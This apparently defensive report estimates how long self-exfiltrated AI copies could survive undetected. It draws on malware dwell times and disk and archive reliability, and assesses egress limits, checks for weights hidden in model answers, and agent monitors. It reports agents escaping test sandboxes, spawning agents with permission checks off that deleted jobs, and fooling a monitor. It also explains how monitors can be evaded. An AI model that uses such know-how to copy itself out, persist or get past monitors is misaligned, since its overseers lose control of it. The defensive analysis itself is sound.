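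Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure operators for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and others. The group rarely used malware once inside, so the five-year figure measures hidden access rather than the life of a single implant.

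Microsoft's researchers detected the first traces of the group while investigating an attack on a port in Houston, according to Tom's Hardware. John Lambert, a Microsoft security executive, told the podcast Malicious Life that the story began when that attack was disclosed in August 2021. When Microsoft published its findings in May 2023, it said the group had been active since mid-2021. Nine months later, the US agencies had signs of access going back to early 2019 or before, so Microsoft's date was more than two years too late.

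Volt Typhoon got into a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, in February 2023. Microsoft's report publicly warned about the group that May, but the utility did not learn of the intrusion until the FBI phoned in November, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*.

The SolarWinds backdoor went unfound for about nine months. Russian intelligence officers put it into updates to the company's network management software, which SolarWinds sent out from March 2020 and about 18,000 customers received. In December the security firm FireEye traced the theft of its own hacking tools back to the updates. Its investigation had started with a routine alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account, and the employee said the phone belonged to someone else.

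Routine monitoring exposed the SolarWinds implant, but at a company full of professional investigators. In May 2020, the US Justice Department had already noticed odd traffic from a server running the same software, as Wired reported three years later. The department called in outside experts, but nobody worked out that thousands of other customers had the same problem. As in several of the AI incidents, people saw a sign months before anyone understood it.

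Luck mattered most in the case of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust put a backdoor into a version released in late February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it 34 days later. He was measuring the performance of database software when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and he investigated. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. If he had ignored the delay, it would probably have reached a very large number of servers within months.

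The oldest case is fast16, sabotage software that introduced small errors into high-precision calculations used in engineering and physics. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates the software's core components to 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Someone uploaded one of the main files to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, nearly a decade before SentinelLABS published its analysis. At that point, only one of those products flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

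SentinelLABS also found sabotage software while looking for something else. Its researchers wanted to know who had first built sophisticated Windows malware around a particular scripting language, so they searched old collections for early examples. One unremarkable-looking file contained the name "fast16", which also appears in an NSA list that leaked in 2017. The list was a guide for the agency's hackers to other software they might find on a target machine, and its advice on fast16 was "Nothing to see here". At least one intelligence service had therefore apparently known about fast16 for years.

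The two-decade gap between fast16's creation and its public identification is evidence that a file can sit in plain view for years without anyone recognising it. The gap is not a dwell time, because nobody has shown how long fast16 ran in any victim's network, and its central component can't run on Windows 7 or later.

### What the record leaves out

These five cases are famous because they are unusual. Antivirus software removes a great deal of ordinary malware soon after it arrives, and those removals rarely get long reports. The cases show that implants can stay hidden for a year or more and are often found by chance or during an unrelated investigation, but they don't show how common such long stays are.

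An opposite bias makes reported dwell times too short, because they include only implants that somebody has found. Suppose intruders plant 100 implants on the same day, and defenders find half of them after 100 days and the rest after 2,000. A report written after one year would give an average dwell time of 100 days, when the true average is 1,050.

This bias is hard to correct because nobody knows how many implants are still in place. US officials told reporters that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims was probably an underestimate, according to The Record. SentinelLABS suspects that malware collections may still contain other important tools from the same era, in old samples that nobody has had a reason to study closely. Published dwell times are therefore good evidence about the intrusions defenders find, but only a lower limit on how long the best-hidden ones last.

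### Ways of finding dormant software

The most direct way to find software that isn't running is to compare files with known-good versions. A defender computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each file and checks it against that of the manufacturer's released version. Changing even one character of a file produces a different hash, so the comparison finds altered or unexpected files whether or not they have ever run. The check fails if the manufacturer's own version is compromised, as in the SolarWinds case, where a customer's files would have matched the released version exactly.

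Defenders can also scan stored files for features of known malware. Fingerprints of known implants were little use against BRICKSTORM, because Yoder and colleagues never saw the same sample at two victims. The team found that the most effective way to detect BRICKSTORM's files was to use rules describing features the samples shared. The same rules work on backups, which may preserve an implant that the intruder has since deleted. But nobody can write such a rule until someone has found and studied a first sample, which took two decades for fast16.

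SentinelLABS has turned its fast16 investigation into a test of whether frontier models can do the whole analysis on their own. If they can do it reliably, defenders could re-examine far more old files than human analysts have time for.

Examining a machine's memory shows which programs are loaded at that moment, including any that left no file on the disk. It won't show an implant that is stored on the disk but hasn't been started. Some equipment also makes memory difficult to examine. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, warns that investigators may then have too little evidence to confirm that an intruder is there or to decide how much to clean up.

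Looking for rare outbound connections also works only when the implant is active. Most implants contact their operators at some point, and this stands out on a machine that normally connects to very few others. Yoder and colleagues give the example of specialised equipment that should contact the internet only to download updates and send crash reports to its manufacturer, and they would treat any other established connection from it as very suspicious. Dragos, the security company that helped the Littleton utility, recommends a similar check inside the network, comparing unusual movement between machines with the traffic that staff would expect. Neither check will find an implant while it is sending nothing.

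The last method is to search old logs for newly discovered signs of an implant. After FireEye published the signs of the SolarWinds backdoor, for example, other organisations could check whether their own machines had shown them months earlier. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts worked similarly. This method can find an implant that is inactive during the search, but only if its earlier activity left a record that still exists.

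Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which would cover less than a quarter of an average BRICKSTORM stay. Kutscher points out that they therefore can't see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion spread. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer and copying them to central storage straight away, so that an intruder who later takes over a machine can't erase the record. It also recommends an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs.

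All of these methods depend on defenders knowing which machines they have. Yoder and colleagues put a complete inventory ahead of all the searches on their list and suggest scanning the network for live addresses missing from the security team's reports.

### How well the comparison fits AI copies

Size is the most obvious difference between an implant and an AI model. The main fast16 file is about 315 KB, while the weights of Qwen3.6-27B are 54 GB, about 170,000 times larger. A file that big appears near the top of any list of the largest files on a disk. A half-second delay led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor, and a large model running on a machine in regular use would slow it down far more.

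Implant dwell times therefore probably overstate how long a large running copy would go unfound, at least on machines that somebody pays attention to. They are a better guide to stored copies, which, like idle implants, are hard to notice mainly because they do nothing. The size of a weight file helps defenders only where such files are unusual. An unexplained 54 GB file is worth investigating in an ordinary office, but one more model is unlikely to attract attention on a research cluster that already holds hundreds.

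Agents made of text files come closest to implants in size. An OpenClaw agent's files take up roughly 50 kilobytes, compared with 45 for fast16's central component. Such files are also harder to recognise by their content than implants are, because plain-language instructions and notes look like any other documents, and because they change as the agent works, so there is no known-good version to compare them with.

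| Method | An implant that isn't running | Stored weights | A running model | An agent made of text files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing files with known-good versions | Can find it | Shows a very large extra file | Shows the weights, if they are on the disk | Shows new files, but they look ordinary |
| Examining memory | Misses it | Misses them | Shows many gigabytes in use | Shows the harness, if it is running |
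| Looking for rare outbound connections | Misses it | Misses them once they have arrived | Shows any contact with outside machines | Shows calls to a model provider, which may be common on that network |
| Searching old logs | Finds it if it left a record | May show the original transfer | May show the transfer, logins and later activity | May show logins and calls to the provider |

When a hidden agent sends requests to a model provider, the provider may be able to search its records of them. Defenders lack this advantage against ordinary implants, and no outside company had a comparable record of what BRICKSTORM's operators did. Mandiant describes two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that also send requests to a language model while they run. These are small programs that use a model, not copies of an AI, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the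 direct result of AI.

How long an implant stays hidden also depends on the people behind it. The intruders in these cases were mostly skilled professionals, and several of the groups could wait for years. CISA found that Volt Typhoon did very little inside a network once it had working accounts, apparently because it aimed to keep access for later. A running AI copy that has to earn money to pay for its servers can't be that inactive. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed a new implant after the victim had begun to investigate, which took close attention and good judgement. The agents that METR studied in early 2026 were poor at this sort of thing, so they would have been unlikely to stay hidden for 393 days.

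But hiding a copy takes much less skill if nobody is looking for it. The Littleton utility, a small organisation that had struggled to keep up with security threats, learned of its intruder from the FBI. For a stored copy, or a small agent on a neglected server, how closely the owner watches the machine probably matters more than how clever the AI is.

Defenders would have less time to deal with copies that spread than with a single implant. Mandiant's median of 14 days covers only discovery, not removal, and is already more than three times the 4.3 days that defenders had in the earlier illustration. But rapid copying would also create more transfers and logins for defenders to notice, so they might well find the first copy sooner than they would find a patient spy. Copies that had stopped spreading would be the most likely to stay hidden for as long as the implants in these reports.

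## How long unattended data and machines last

Skilled people looked after most of the implants that stayed hidden for years. A hidden AI copy might have nobody to look after it. It would then last only until its disk failed or, if it was running, until something else it depended on failed. There are good figures on how long disks last, but far fewer measurements of how long neglected programs keep running.

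### Disk failure

The best public figures on disks come from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes failure data on its own drives. In the second quarter of 2026, 1,498 of its roughly 354,000 drives failed, an annualised failure rate of 1.73% (Doyle, 2026, *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*). The company calculates this rate by dividing the number of failures by the total time its drives were running (Klein, 2023), which was about 31.6 million days, or 86,400 years, that quarter.

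The annualized disk failure rate of 1.73% was the highest for any quarter in some time. Backblaze (2026) gives an annualized rate of 1.39% over the whole time its current models have been in service. If the rate stayed at 1.73%, about 92% of disks would still work after five years and 84% after ten.

Disk failure rates vary a good deal between disk models and tend to rise with age. One 10 TB model with an average age of eight and a half years failed at 9.33% a year, while a much newer 22 TB model failed at 0.55%. But old disks have become more reliable. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* reports that the peak failure rate across disk ages was 14.24% in 2021, at seven years and nine months, and 4.25% in 2025, at ten years and three months.

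Backblaze stresses that its disk failure rates depend on people actively managing the risk of failure. For example, when some of its drives had a fault that appeared when they were switched off and on again, staff restarted those systems less often. Nobody would manage that risk on a forgotten machine, so its disks may well fail sooner.

Old disks also go out of use more often because their owners retire them than because they fail. Backblaze had 8,910 of one 8 TB Seagate model at the end of March 2026 and 6,903 at the end of June, but only 38 failed in between. The company therefore retired roughly 50 for every one that failed. It was evidently phasing this model out, so the ratio isn't typical of younger disks, but it suggests that a file on ageing equipment is more likely to be lost when the owner replaces the equipment than when the equipment wears out.

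### Silent damage

A disk can also keep working but return the wrong data. *Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, 2008) lists several causes. A component may garble data on its way to the disk, or the disk may write only part of a block, or write the block in the wrong place and destroy the data there. Storage systems detect such damage with a checksum, which changes if the data does, like a hash.

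StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), a post on a data storage blog, describes a test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A program wrote a 2 GB file to more than 3,000 computers every two hours for five weeks and read it back each time. It found 500 errors on 100 computers. That is about one error per 5,000 GB written, so writing a 54 GB weight file once would carry roughly a 1% risk of an error. The risk would be lower on most machines, because the errors were concentrated on a few computers and most came from a single firmware bug, which CERN then fixed. The test also provides little evidence about data that has been on a disk for years.

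The effect of such an error on an AI model depends on where it falls. A damaged region of 64 KB, the most common size in the CERN test, would cover about 32,000 of the 27 billion numbers in that file. The model might work almost as well as before, or it might produce nonsense if some of those numbers became enormous. The text files that make up a small agent are much smaller, so an error is less likely to hit them, and a wrong letter in a note seldom matters.

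Damage of this kind builds up in data that nobody reads. Many storage systems therefore "scrub" their disks, reading everything at regular intervals to look for errors. Scrubbing found over 60% of the unreadable sectors in one large set of drives, according to StorageMojo's *Latent sector errors in disk drives* (2008). A stored AI copy would benefit from this maintenance automatically on a well-run storage system, for as long as the system's owner kept the file, but not on a neglected machine.

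### Why archives lose data

Archivists face many threats besides disk failure. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, an influential analysis from the mid-2000s, Baker, Shah and colleagues list threats including disasters, operator mistakes, attacks, obsolete formats, lost encryption keys, organisations that close and budgets that run out. They consider economic failures the biggest threat to digital preservation.

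Data can survive physically but no longer be of any use. When a large IT company closed a research lab, staff copied its projects to tape and sent the tapes to another lab, which had no record of what was on them. By the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell which tape held what, and there was too much to go through. A hidden AI copy could become useless in the same way if the only person or program with information about it disappeared.

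Baker and colleagues argue that archives can best protect data by detecting damage quickly, repairing it automatically and keeping copies independent of one another. LOCKSS, a system from Stanford University's libraries, follows these principles by keeping many copies on cheap, loosely connected computers and constantly auditing them, so that a good copy can replace a damaged one. A typical item in an archive may go unread for longer than a disk lasts, so if the archive waited for a reader to discover the damage, the other copies might have decayed too.

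Independence between copies matters because a shared weakness can destroy them all at once. If one administrator controls ten copies, a single mistaken command can delete all ten. The British Library guards against this in its archive by letting no administrator affect more than one copy.

### A calculation for an ordinary archive

Suppose an archive keeps 10 copies of a document in separate places and never checks them. Each copy has a constant loss rate of 10% a year, which is well above Backblaze's failure rate because it also covers accidents, deletion and discarded equipment. The chance that a given copy lasts t years is then e^(−0.1t), or 13.5% for 20 years. The chance that all ten are lost within 20 years is (1 − 0.135)^10, or about 23%, so there is a 77% chance that at least one survives.

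Extra copies without repair prolong the document's life only slowly. When n copies remain, the next loss comes after 10/n years on average, so the average time until the last copy disappears is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years

The second copy adds five years to this average, the tenth adds one year and the hundredth adds about five weeks.

| Copies, never checked or repaired | Average time until the last one disappears | Chance that at least one lasts 20 years | Chance that at least one lasts 50 years |
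|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 15 years | 25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 29 years | 77% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 52 years | Over 99.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 75 years | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Repair makes a much bigger difference. If the archive checks its copies once a year and replaces any it has lost, the document disappears only if every copy fails within the same year. With two copies, the chance of this is about 0.9% a year. The document then has an 83% chance of lasting 20 years, which is higher than with ten copies that nobody checks.

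These figures all assume that copies are lost independently. If there were also a 2% chance each year of an event that destroys every copy, the document would last at most 50 years on average, even with a thousand copies and perfect repair. For AI copies, such an event could be the closure of an account they all depend on, or a search that finds all of them.

### Why unattended programs stop sooner

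A stored document survives as long as any one of its copies does, but a running program stops if any one of the things it needs fails. Besides hardware, power, credentials and money, it usually needs several outside services to keep behaving as they did when someone set it up. If a program depends on five such things, and each fails independently at a rate of 10% a year, the program's failure rate is 50% a year. It lasts two years on average and has about an 8% chance of lasting five.

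Many of these failures are scheduled rather than random. Websites and other online services prove their identity with digital certificates, which expire on a fixed date. In March 2026 the maximum life of a new public web certificate fell from 398 days to 200, and the industry plans to cut it to 47 days by 2029. Software can renew certificates automatically, but that software has to keep working too. Passwords and payment cards also expire. AI companies withdraw old models, so an agent that requests a particular model will eventually get an error.

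Stored data can also be lost when a customer stops paying. Baker and colleagues describe a customer of the photo service Ofoto who lost all her pictures because she had not bought anything within the required period. The company had sent warnings, but to an old email address.

Careful preparation keeps a system running only for a while without people on site. Baker and colleagues also describe a system that lost its data centre in the attacks of 11 September 2001. It switched to a backup site across a river, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and the backup eventually could not continue unattended.

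Published measurements of how long abandoned services keep running are hard to find, so the 10% rates above are only illustrative. An average would also hide large differences. A program that uses only its own machine could run for years in a building where somebody else pays for the electricity, while one that rents GPUs might stop at the first missed payment. Some old worms still circulate, but only by spreading to new machines.

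An AI agent may also be able to fix problems that would stop an ordinary program. In METR's assessment, an agent whose account had run out of credit looked for a free model elsewhere, and in Anthropic's tests, a small model got another model running on most kinds of unfamiliar hardware. Estimates based on ordinary software therefore probably understate a capable agent's chances of lasting. But nobody has shown that an agent can keep fixing such problems for years, and a small mistake can stop it for good, since an agent that loses its only password, for example, may have no way to get back in.

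### Whether error correction could preserve an AI indefinitely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) discuss much longer lifetimes in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values or goals perfectly. They think AGI-based institutions could then pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

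Formation Research, an organisation that studies how features of the world could become permanently fixed, argues that a digital file can record complex values, that error correction can keep the record accurate, and that copies in many places protect it from local disasters. Digital copying has an advantage over handing values down through people because each copy can be identical to the original.

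In the archive calculation, with ten independent copies and a check every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is about 6 in 100 billion. The document's expected life is therefore about 16 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that something carries out the repairs every year for 16 billion years. Disks would need replacing about a billion times, which takes factories, raw materials and power. In Finnveden and colleagues' scenario, the AGI-based institutions would provide all this. A hidden copy on someone else's server has no such support, and most of what keeps it running belongs to people who would remove it if they found it.

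As Formation Research quotes it, the claim is also that only "worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action" could interrupt such an institution. A search by defenders is intelligent action, so the original argument doesn't imply that a hidden copy would survive one. The argument becomes relevant to hidden copies only if AI systems already control a good part of the economy, and by then they would hardly need to hide.

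Formation Research accepts the argument but notes that nobody has worked on it explicitly since. It suggests countermeasures such as adding random errors to an AI's weights or designing the AI to stop working after a set time. Both require access to the system, so they can't be applied to a copy that nobody has found. A built-in time limit might help if every copy inherited it, though Formation Research acknowledges it would fail against an AI that can modify itself.

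### What this means for an investigation

Defenders can't count on a stored copy to decay before they find it. At a loss rate of 10% a year, it would have a 95% chance of outlasting a six-month investigation. Evidence of how the copy got there may disappear much sooner, since many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Saving the logs at the start of an investigation is therefore worthwhile, even if searching the disks has to wait.

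Copies that maintain themselves would last longer but would be easier to find. Maintenance involves reading the files, comparing them and replacing damaged ones. Doing this across several machines requires connections and working credentials for each machine. All of this can show up in logs, and an investigator who finds one copy may be able to follow its connections to the rest. Unconnected copies don't give investigators this lead, but nothing replaces them when they fail.

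A running copy also has to deal with bills, logins and software changes, and if it can't, it will probably stop on its own. Its files may stay on the disk for years afterwards, so defenders who see its traffic end still have to find the machine and check what is on it.

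## Watching for theft and unauthorised activity

A copy of an AI system could sit on a neglected disk for years, but making one usually involves accessing the weights, moving a large file or starting a new program. Each of these steps gives a defender a chance to stop the copying or at least notice it.

### Restricting access to the weights

The most basic protection is to give few people and programs access to the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation, which lets an employee open the weights only after a colleague approves the request.

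Two-person approval is a good defence against a stolen password or one dishonest employee. It is weaker if the second person approves requests out of habit, which becomes more likely when agents generate many routine requests. Anthropic's descriptions don't include the share of requests that approvers refuse, so outsiders can't tell how much scrutiny a request gets.

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says these controls are meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not attackers working for states or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An agent that helps to run those systems would have much the same access, and Anthropic acknowledges that it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. The stated protection is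 therefore stronger against outside thieves than against the company's own agents.

Outsiders also can't confirm how well the controls work. According to a security practitioner's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists ten controls in the report but redacts caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Other developers may well have similar controls. Companies have good reasons to keep such details secret, so a company's silence is weak evidence about whether it has them.

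### What an egress limit buys

Model weights are large, so limiting how much data can leave a network (an egress limit) slows their theft. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 TB (2,000 GB) and the company allows only 20 GB a day to leave the network that holds them. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to get the weights out.

Anthropic described its egress limits as "preliminary" in 2025 and has since listed them among its main controls. Its public accounts don't include the limit, so the 20 GB figure here is only an illustration.

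| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 20 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A large frontier model | 2 TB | 100 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 500 GB | 25 days |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter | 54 GB | 2.7 days |
| The same small model, compressed | 17.5 GB | 21 hours |
| An agent made of text files | 50 KB | Under a second |

The delay gives defenders time to find the theft before it is complete. A hundred days is about seven times the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, but less than the 122-day median for espionage intrusions. Halving the limit to 10 GB a day would give defenders 200 days. If defenders interrupt the transfer on day 90, the thief has an incomplete file, which probably won't run properly.

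A long enough delay may also make the stolen model obsolete by the time the last piece arrives, though this helps more when the thief is a competitor than when the worry is that the model is dangerous.

An egress limit has to apply to the total data leaving the network. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Each server's share of a 2 TB model would be 200 MB, so a limit on individual machines would achieve little.

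As the table shows, the limits protect smaller files less, and they don't protect open-weight models or copies that stay on the developer's own servers. Anthropic still found setting up the limits useful in itself, because it had to work out where its data was going.

### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

A company that sells access to a model can't block all outgoing traffic, because its customers expect answers. According to Rinberg and colleagues, hundreds of gigabytes of data often move in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day. An intruder who controlled the servers could use steganography, hiding pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. This is possible because there are usually several reasonable choices for the next word.

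The defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's random choices. Software generates them from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server recomputes the choices for a random sample of these records and looks for tokens the model should not have chosen.

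The trusted server can check an answer without generating it again. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, and a single pass gives the model's probabilities at every position. This uses the hardware much more efficiently than producing one token at a time, so checking an answer should take roughly a third to a fifth as much hardware time as generating it.

Honest servers don't always reproduce their answers exactly, though. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one is picked. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that rounding could explain, and an attacker could still hide some data in the choice between accepted tokens.

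Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, they calculated that their detector would cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. At 1 TB of outgoing text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what could leak unnoticed, whatever method the attacker used.

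The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of results gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A service that checks a billion tokens a day would have up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second.

Checking a small sample of messages can be enough to detect hidden data. The paper assumes an average message of 2 KB, so 1 TB a day is about 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would pick up about 1,000 of these each day. The extra computing would cost less than 0.01% of what the company spends generating answers. The company would also have to maintain the trusted server and keep logs that an intruder can't alter. The scheme fails if an intruder controls the server or the logs, or can predict which messages the server will check.

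*DiFR* (2025), a paper on the same kind of checking, recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to reliably detect servers that are not running a model as they should. Checking a batch this size can show that something is wrong, but not which answer is responsible.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might alter so little of each answer that no single one looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with this by keeping a running score across many answers.

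For example, suppose 10% of harmless answers contain a mismatch of a certain kind. The score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without one. For harmless traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. A theorem from 1939, Ville's inequality, then guarantees that the chance of harmless traffic ever pushing the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If tampering raised the share of answers with a mismatch to half, the score would typically pass 200 after about 13 answers.

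The actual method averages seven such scores and adjusts the multipliers as evidence comes in. It allows another 0.5% for error in measuring the harmless rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. That guarantee applies only while normal traffic resembles the traffic used for the measurement, so a change in the software or in what customers ask may require measuring the rate again.

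In tests on four open-weight models, the method caught a less informed attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tried a simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' token labels. It went off on nearly every harmless stream and never on this attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the labels.

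The new method did much worse against an attacker with more inside information. It caught this attacker on two of the four models when the leak was fast enough, but almost never on the other two within 250 answers. The leaks it missed were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and 1 TB of text a day, a 1 TB model would take about three years to leak, assuming four bytes of text per token. But a password is much smaller than a model, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still leak.

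### Monitoring what agents do

Output checking can show that a server has tampered with a model's answers, but not whether an untampered agent is using its tools to copy files or start programs. To detect this, companies use another model as a monitor, which reads records of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. An offline monitor reads these records after the agent has acted, while a blocking monitor can stop an action before it takes effect.

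Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its offline monitors. The table gives figures from the April 2026 update for one monitor, which reads the agent's instructions and output, then reasons about them before giving a verdict.

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Attempts at a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, with the agent's reasoning | 97% |
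| A harder monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| Medium-effort attack strategies from METR's tester | 7.5 out of 10 |
| The best strategy METR's tester devised | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The high figures are encouraging for agents that misbehave clumsily while trying to finish a task, as in most incidents so far. The figure near zero applies to an agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and exploit these weaknesses reliably, and has withheld the details so that future models don't learn them from the internet. This is sensible, but secrecy becomes less effective as models get better at finding the weaknesses themselves.

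In experiments by METR, detection accuracy depended on how capable the monitoring model was relative to the agent, so a company that upgrades its agents may also have to upgrade its monitors.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

If attempts to make hidden copies are rare, very few of a monitor's alarms will be real, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary traffic. Suppose a company logs a billion agent actions a day, 100 of which belong to such an attempt. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 real alarms and about 10 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 111,000 is real.

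A second filter helps but doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's second filter removes 95% of the first monitor's flags, and in a small test it kept four of five planted attacks. In the example, a filter that removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the real ones would leave 72 real alarms among 500,000 false ones. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week. Without a second filter, half the alarms would be real only if the first monitor wrongly flagged just one in about 11 million harmless actions.

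Filtering also discards incidents that people would want to see. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't alert anyone, probably because the second stage screened mainly for more dangerous behaviour.

Companies can reduce false alarms by judging whole tasks rather than single actions. If a billion actions a day came from a million tasks, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 10 million. Companies can also rank alarms by severity, so that people read the worst first.

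OpenAI's published figures suggest that monitoring can keep alerts to a manageable number. Over five months, its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, according to IT Brief UK, a trade publication. That is about seven a day, and many came from OpenAI's own tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is a useful check, but it doesn't cover hidden copies, because employees can't report what they haven't noticed.

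### Whether one attempt would be enough

Anthropic argues that its monitors don't have to catch every attempt, because a model that tried something dangerous would probably try more than once. If a model decides independently whether to act at each of many opportunities, with the same probability each time, the chance that it acts exactly once is at most about 37%. The model is therefore more likely than not to either never act or give the monitors at least two chances to catch it.

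The calculation is correct, but it offers less protection against hidden copies than against most other misbehaviour. If a company catches a model's second attempt to write bad code, it can repair the first. If the first attempt put a copy on somebody else's machine, catching the second only gives the company a reason to start looking for it. Anthropic itself limits the argument mainly to harm it can undo.

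The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. He points out that Anthropic did not notice its test agents had internet access until OpenAI's troubles prompted a review. This is a strong objection to any claim that Anthropic would notice a model copying itself out, although those tests were largely outside the monitoring that the claim relies on.

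### Closing the gaps in coverage

In April 2026, Anthropic's offline monitors covered all the reasoning from its most common agent tools, but well under 1% of some other internal traffic. They also excluded training runs and most tests. These gaps are a more serious weakness than a detection rate of 87%, because the monitors cannot detect an agent working outside the areas they cover.

One incident in the August report shows how such a gap can arise by accident. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. rud.is notes that people found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.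 If the extra agents had quietly kept running, they would have met METR's definition of a rogue deployment.

After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic announced several fixes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One is a monitor that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

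Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the earlier incidents. According to Anthropic, the offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 break-in had read the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation and accepted them. Reading an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here it made the monitor worse. A check on whether the machine had connected to the internet would not have relied on the model's statements.

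### Credentials and new jobs

A company can also restrict an agent by limiting its credentials. Anthropic requires its most powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which shortens the time a thief can use a stolen session. Its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. By August 2026 the company had reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It had also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating.

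These measures are weaker if an agent works under an employee's login, because the logs don't separate the agent's actions from the person's. Giving each agent its own identity, with only the access its task needs, would make its actions easier to trace. If that access had an expiry date, a forgotten agent would eventually lose it unless someone renewed it.

A case from April 2026 shows how long a stolen key can go unnoticed. Contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, but an agent made of text files needs a key like this to run, so protecting the weights would not have stopped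 someone from running one.

Misuse of a key may be visible only as a pattern across many requests. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks that used customers' compromised accounts or keys only by examining requests over time. This is one reason it is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models. Keeping data improves detection but reduces privacy, and some customers chose the service because it kept nothing.

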